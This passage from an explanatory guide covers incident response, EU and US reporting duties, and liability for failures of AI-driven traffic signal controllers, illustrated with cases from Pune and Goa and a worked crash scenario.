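Crash statistics take years to show whether a controller makes roads safer, but a single serious failure needs a response the same day. The authority should define in advance which failures must be reported, so that the operator on duty doesn't have to decide whether an unusual queue qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction very broadly, as any function that doesn't work as intended or performance below what the vendor documented. This could include a camera that misses one cyclist, so an authority needs narrower thresholds. The ones below are illustrative.

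| Failure | Threshold for an incident record | First evidence to check |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any injury, or any collision inside the junction | Event log, for the signals each road user had |
| Dangerous display | Crossing greens, a missing yellow, or a sudden drop between two speed signs | Conflict monitor's memory, or the record of posted limits |
| Gridlock | An emergency vehicle held for more than a minute | The vehicle's location record, and video |
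| Repeated fallback | Three unplanned switches in a week | Power and fault records |
| Silent loss of a sensor | No fault reported, but the sensor disagrees with its neighbour for 15 minutes in busy traffic | Raw sensor data, and video |

The last failure, in which a camera keeps sending the same image of an empty road, is the hardest to notice. It may not trigger an alarm, as a loss of images does, and the controller will behave as if the road were empty.

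### The first day

1. **Make the junction safe.** Staff switch to the fallback plan and confirm on video that it is running. If the failure involves a sensor, the plan must not depend on that sensor. They also decide whether other junctions with the same software version should switch.
2. **Preserve the records.** They copy the video first, because many systems overwrite it within days, then the event log, decision log, conflict monitor's memory and operators' actions. They save the model, limits and settings with their fingerprints, note any clock errors, and suspend updates, retraining and automatic deletion.
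3. **Notify.** They tell the vendor, and the police if someone is hurt. They then check which regulators and insurers need a report, since some deadlines are only 24 hours.
4. **Reconstruct.** An engineer puts all the records on one timeline and replays the inputs through the saved version, first as recorded and then with the suspected fault corrected.

Like replay in testing, the corrected replay can't show how a different choice would have changed the traffic that followed. Estimating that effect requires a simulation.

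Repairs can destroy evidence, so a technician who replaces a frozen camera should keep the old one, and nobody should restore an earlier model before saving the one that failed. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the vendor must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, hardware replacements, changed settings, overwritten training data and modified logs as relevant alterations. Switching to the fallback plan should be allowed, because it is a safety measure and leaves the model intact.

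### The EU duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
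- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which normally run from the moment the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
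| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These are outer limits. In an ordinary case, the vendor must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, though it can send an incomplete report first. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. A road authority that identifies a serious incident must tell the vendor immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the Commission would transfer the vendor's reporting duties to the authority.

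Indirect harm counts, so when gridlock delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death qualifies if the patient would probably have survived without the delay. The gridlock itself, however serious, almost certainly doesn't qualify because it is reversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include infrastructure that needs rebuilding and a rail junction that would take years to replace.

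On the Commission's reading, however, the vendor of a traffic controller wouldn't have to report even the death. Article 73(9) limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights when the provider is subject to other EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The Commission applies this exception to all the infrastructure in point 2 of Annex III, including road traffic, because the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive and the cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already require reports from those sectors. One of the Commission's examples of a reportable breach is a system that systematically cuts power to low-income areas. By analogy, a vendor might have to report a controller that gave poor districts much longer waits.

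This reading is open to challenge. Article 73(9) refers to *providers* with equivalent duties, while the Commission describes the two directives as binding critical, essential or important entities, and a small signal vendor may be none of these. The duties don't look equivalent either, since a fatal collision may close one junction for two hours without significantly disrupting an essential service. Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission says that irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the exception. Until this is settled, a vendor should report a death, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missing one.

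The European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents and a reporting template for consultation on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after the July amendment, reports that no final version had appeared and that several member states still had to appoint authorities. A vendor in some countries might therefore not know where to send a report.

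Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Act's amended Article 113 does not postpone it. The rules that make a traffic controller high-risk are postponed, however, so the reporting duty should have no practical effect on one before 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority can require the same reports by contract.

### Cybersecurity reports

A failure may also need a report under cybersecurity or resilience law, sometimes from a different party:

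| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CER Directive | A critical entity, such as a designated road authority | Incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service, or could | 24 hours |
| NIS2 | An essential or important entity | Significant incidents, including those that could severely disrupt its services | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month of the notification |
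| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report |

According to the European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report since 11 September 2026, whatever the product's risk class under the AI Act. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. For a vulnerability, it is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers file through a single EU platform, which passes the report to a national computer-security response team. A control policy that makes traffic on side roads wait too long is not a security incident, but an intruder changing the signal timings through a flaw in the vendor's software probably is.

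NIS2's definition of an incident, as the European Commission quotes it, includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, so a failed data link could qualify even without an attacker if the disruption is severe. If the cameras record identifiable people, a leak of the footage may also require a report under data-protection law.

### The timetable California deleted

An earlier version of SB 833, the California bill on human approval of AI decisions, would have required far more reports than Article 73. It defined an "AI adverse event" to include any death, any serious injury needing medical treatment, and any significant disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour. Two hours of gridlock could therefore have qualified. Any system failure that needed manual intervention to restore service could also have qualified, so a report might have been required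 whenever a technician had to reset a controller.

The deadlines in CalMatters' copy depended on the danger:

- 4 hours for an ongoing urgent threat to public health or safety
- 24 hours for death or serious injury
- 72 hours for significant disruption or compromised data
- 14 days for anything else

The report would have included details an investigator would want: the vendor, the version number, the relevant training data and the state of human oversight at the time. The clause also applied to "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure, a definition broad enough to cover cities and vendors.

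The clause's enforcement provisions were weak. The maximum penalty was $500 for each week of delay, or about $26,000 for a year. An event counted as detected on the first business day when the operator knew or should have known of it, so the four-hour period for a failure found on Saturday might not have started until Monday. Legislators deleted the whole clause before the bill stalled.

Some federal rules come close to covering signal failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles, but its order covers the vehicles, not the signals. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, under a rule that CISA has to write. CISA's 2024 proposal included local governments serving at least 50,000 people. An American authority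 should check the current status of that rule, and ask its state transport department about state law and grant conditions, before concluding that it has nothing to report.

### Pune and Goa: power, cameras and unanswered letters

"Smart" signals can fail for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Pune, India, installed an adaptive system at 125 junctions for 1.25 billion rupees, and many of the signals frequently shut down. The contractor blamed interruptions to the power supply, according to Urunkar's undated news report, *Pune*. City officials replied that the supply was stable, citing a monitoring system that collects data from the electrical cabinets every 20 minutes. They gave the contractor three days to explain the failures in a detailed report and threatened a fine if they found negligence. They would not consider its request for another 130 million rupees for maintenance until it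 submitted the report.

The city's data may not settle the argument. If the system only takes a reading every 20 minutes, it could miss a power interruption of a few seconds, which may be long enough to restart a controller. Comparing a power log from each signal cabinet with the exact shutdown times would give much better evidence. Three days is enough to export such logs but a short time to diagnose 125 junctions, so the city could have demanded the logs first and set a later deadline for the explanation.

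Several organisations also shared responsibility for the system. Construction World's *Pune Smart City Maintains Control of ATMs* reports that a separate Smart City company decided to keep managing it for five years while the city paid for maintenance. The Bridge Chronicle reports that the police refused to take control because the city hadn't supplied studies of vehicle speeds and signal timings. Its later article, *Pune’s Smart Traffic System Eases Congestion, Brings Smoother Commutes* (2025), reports that traffic flow improved at the same number of junctions but some problems remained in the monsoon. Both accounts could be true, since a system can time the lights well whenever it has power.

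The failure at Merces junction in Goa was more basic. The Goan's *AI-driven traffic management system hits a ‘red light’ at Merces junction* (2025) reports that the signals had stopped working and that a traffic camera was hanging loose, so police unplugged it to protect passing riders. The vendor, Beltech AI, had launched the system in March 2023 under a public-private partnership. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the traffic department had written to the Public Works Department and Beltech asking them to replace the signals, but had received no reply. According to a letter, the malfunctioning signals were to blame for the death of a woman rider on 17 October.

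This account comes mostly from one side because Beltech had not yet replied to the newspaper's questions and officials were unavailable. The newspaper gives no signal records for the fatal crash, so it is unclear whether the lights were dark, stuck or working at the time. Nothing in the report suggests that a trained policy produced a bad output.

An authority can often separate these causes by running the fallback plan. If the junction still fails, the likely cause is power, wiring, lamps or the cabinet. If it fails only under learned control, an engineer should check the sensors and data link before suspecting the policy. In Goa, the fallback plan would have been of little use without someone responsible for repairing the lights.

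### When the road authority pays

A road authority's liability depends on national law, and in the United States largely on state law. American states have given up part of their immunity from lawsuits, but they commonly keep it for policy choices, such as which junctions to upgrade first. A claim that staff negligently ignored a broken signal is usually more likely to succeed. Many states also cap damages or set short deadlines for claims.

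California protects public bodies from some claims over the design of public property if an authorised person approved the design beforehand and there is substantial evidence that approving it was reasonable. It is unclear whether a court would extend this protection to a trained policy. An authority that had used test results to approve the exact version of the policy and its limits would have a stronger argument than one that let the vendor change the policy without review.

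English courts are reluctant to hold a highway authority liable for failing to provide a warning, but are more willing if the authority created the danger itself. A misleading signal from a controller looks more like the second case. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held an authority liable under North Rhine-Westphalia's law, without proof of fault, after a faulty signal showed green to crossing traffic.

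### When the vendor pays

An injured person in the EU may also have a claim against the vendor under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which expressly includes software. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law.

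A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. A vendor can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If a vendor sells a sound controller in 2027 and installs a dangerous retrained policy in 2028, it can't escape liability by showing that the first version was sound.

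Only individuals, not companies or cities, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A haulier therefore can't claim for a wrecked lorry, and nobody can claim for time lost in a traffic jam.

Its rules on evidence could matter most for a learned controller, because an injured person has no way to inspect the model. Once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence on request. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets and order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. This duty applies to the defendant, so if the claimant sues only the vendor while the road authority holds the logs, the claimant will have to get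 them through national procedure or freedom-of-information law.

The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the required evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

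Complexity can also lead the court to presume that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely. The court must also presume this when the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. From December 2027, a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements might trigger the second one, but a missing log probably wouldn't be enough, because logging rules mainly help people find out what went wrong.

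Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. Someone who learns of a defect two years after a crash could therefore sue up to five years after the crash. It is reasonable to keep logs from ordinary days for three years, but the authority and the vendor should keep incident records for at least ten.

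### One crash and five explanations

Suppose a car leaves a side road on red at 17:42:20 and hits a cyclist, who spends a week in hospital. The driver says the light had been red for a long time and must have been broken. The approved limits cap the wait at 120 seconds. The learned controller monitors the side road through camera 3, and an old detector loop at the stop line feeds only the event log.

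The event log confirms that the cyclist had green and the driver had red. If it also showed a side-road green at 17:39:50, which the driver had missed, the driver would probably bear most of the blame. Instead, it shows that the loop registered the car at 17:37:50 and that the side road stayed red until the crash, 4 minutes and 30 seconds later. The driver still broke the law, but the controller exceeded its limit by two and a half minutes. The event log can't explain why, so the investigator turns to the decision log:

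| What the decision log and related records show | What went wrong | Who is likely to bear more of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 3 marked healthy, but sending the same empty image since 16:58 | The software didn't recognise a frozen image, so no request started the 120-second limit | Vendor |
| Car detected, limit set to 120 seconds, no intervention | The safety guard failed | Vendor |
| Car detected, limit set to 300 seconds by the authority's engineer | Someone changed an approved limit | Road authority |
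| Camera fault at 16:58, fallback plan at 16:59, learned control restored by an operator at 17:05 | A person cancelled the protection | Road authority |

In the case of the frozen image, the vendor might argue that the authority should have noticed the camera and that the driver should have obeyed the light. Under the directive, another party's fault doesn't reduce what a liable vendor owes the injured person. If the damage came to 200,000 euros, the cyclist could claim all of it from the vendor, which could then try to recover a share from the driver or the authority under national law. In practice, the driver's insurer might pay the cyclist first and then pursue the vendor. If the driver had been injured instead, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because the driver ran the red light.

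The vendor's best defence is probably causation, because the red light was correct and a driver who obeyed it would have hit nobody. The cyclist could reply that very long waits predictably lead people to run red lights. The vendor's own risk analysis would be powerful evidence for the cyclist if it listed that danger.

All this depends on the decision log surviving. If the vendor has the log and refuses a valid disclosure request, the court must presume a defect. If the vendor deleted it, the parties could argue over whether it was still "at the defendant's disposal". If the authority held the only copy and deleted it after six months, the presumption wouldn't apply to the vendor, and the cyclist might be able to recover damages only from the driver.
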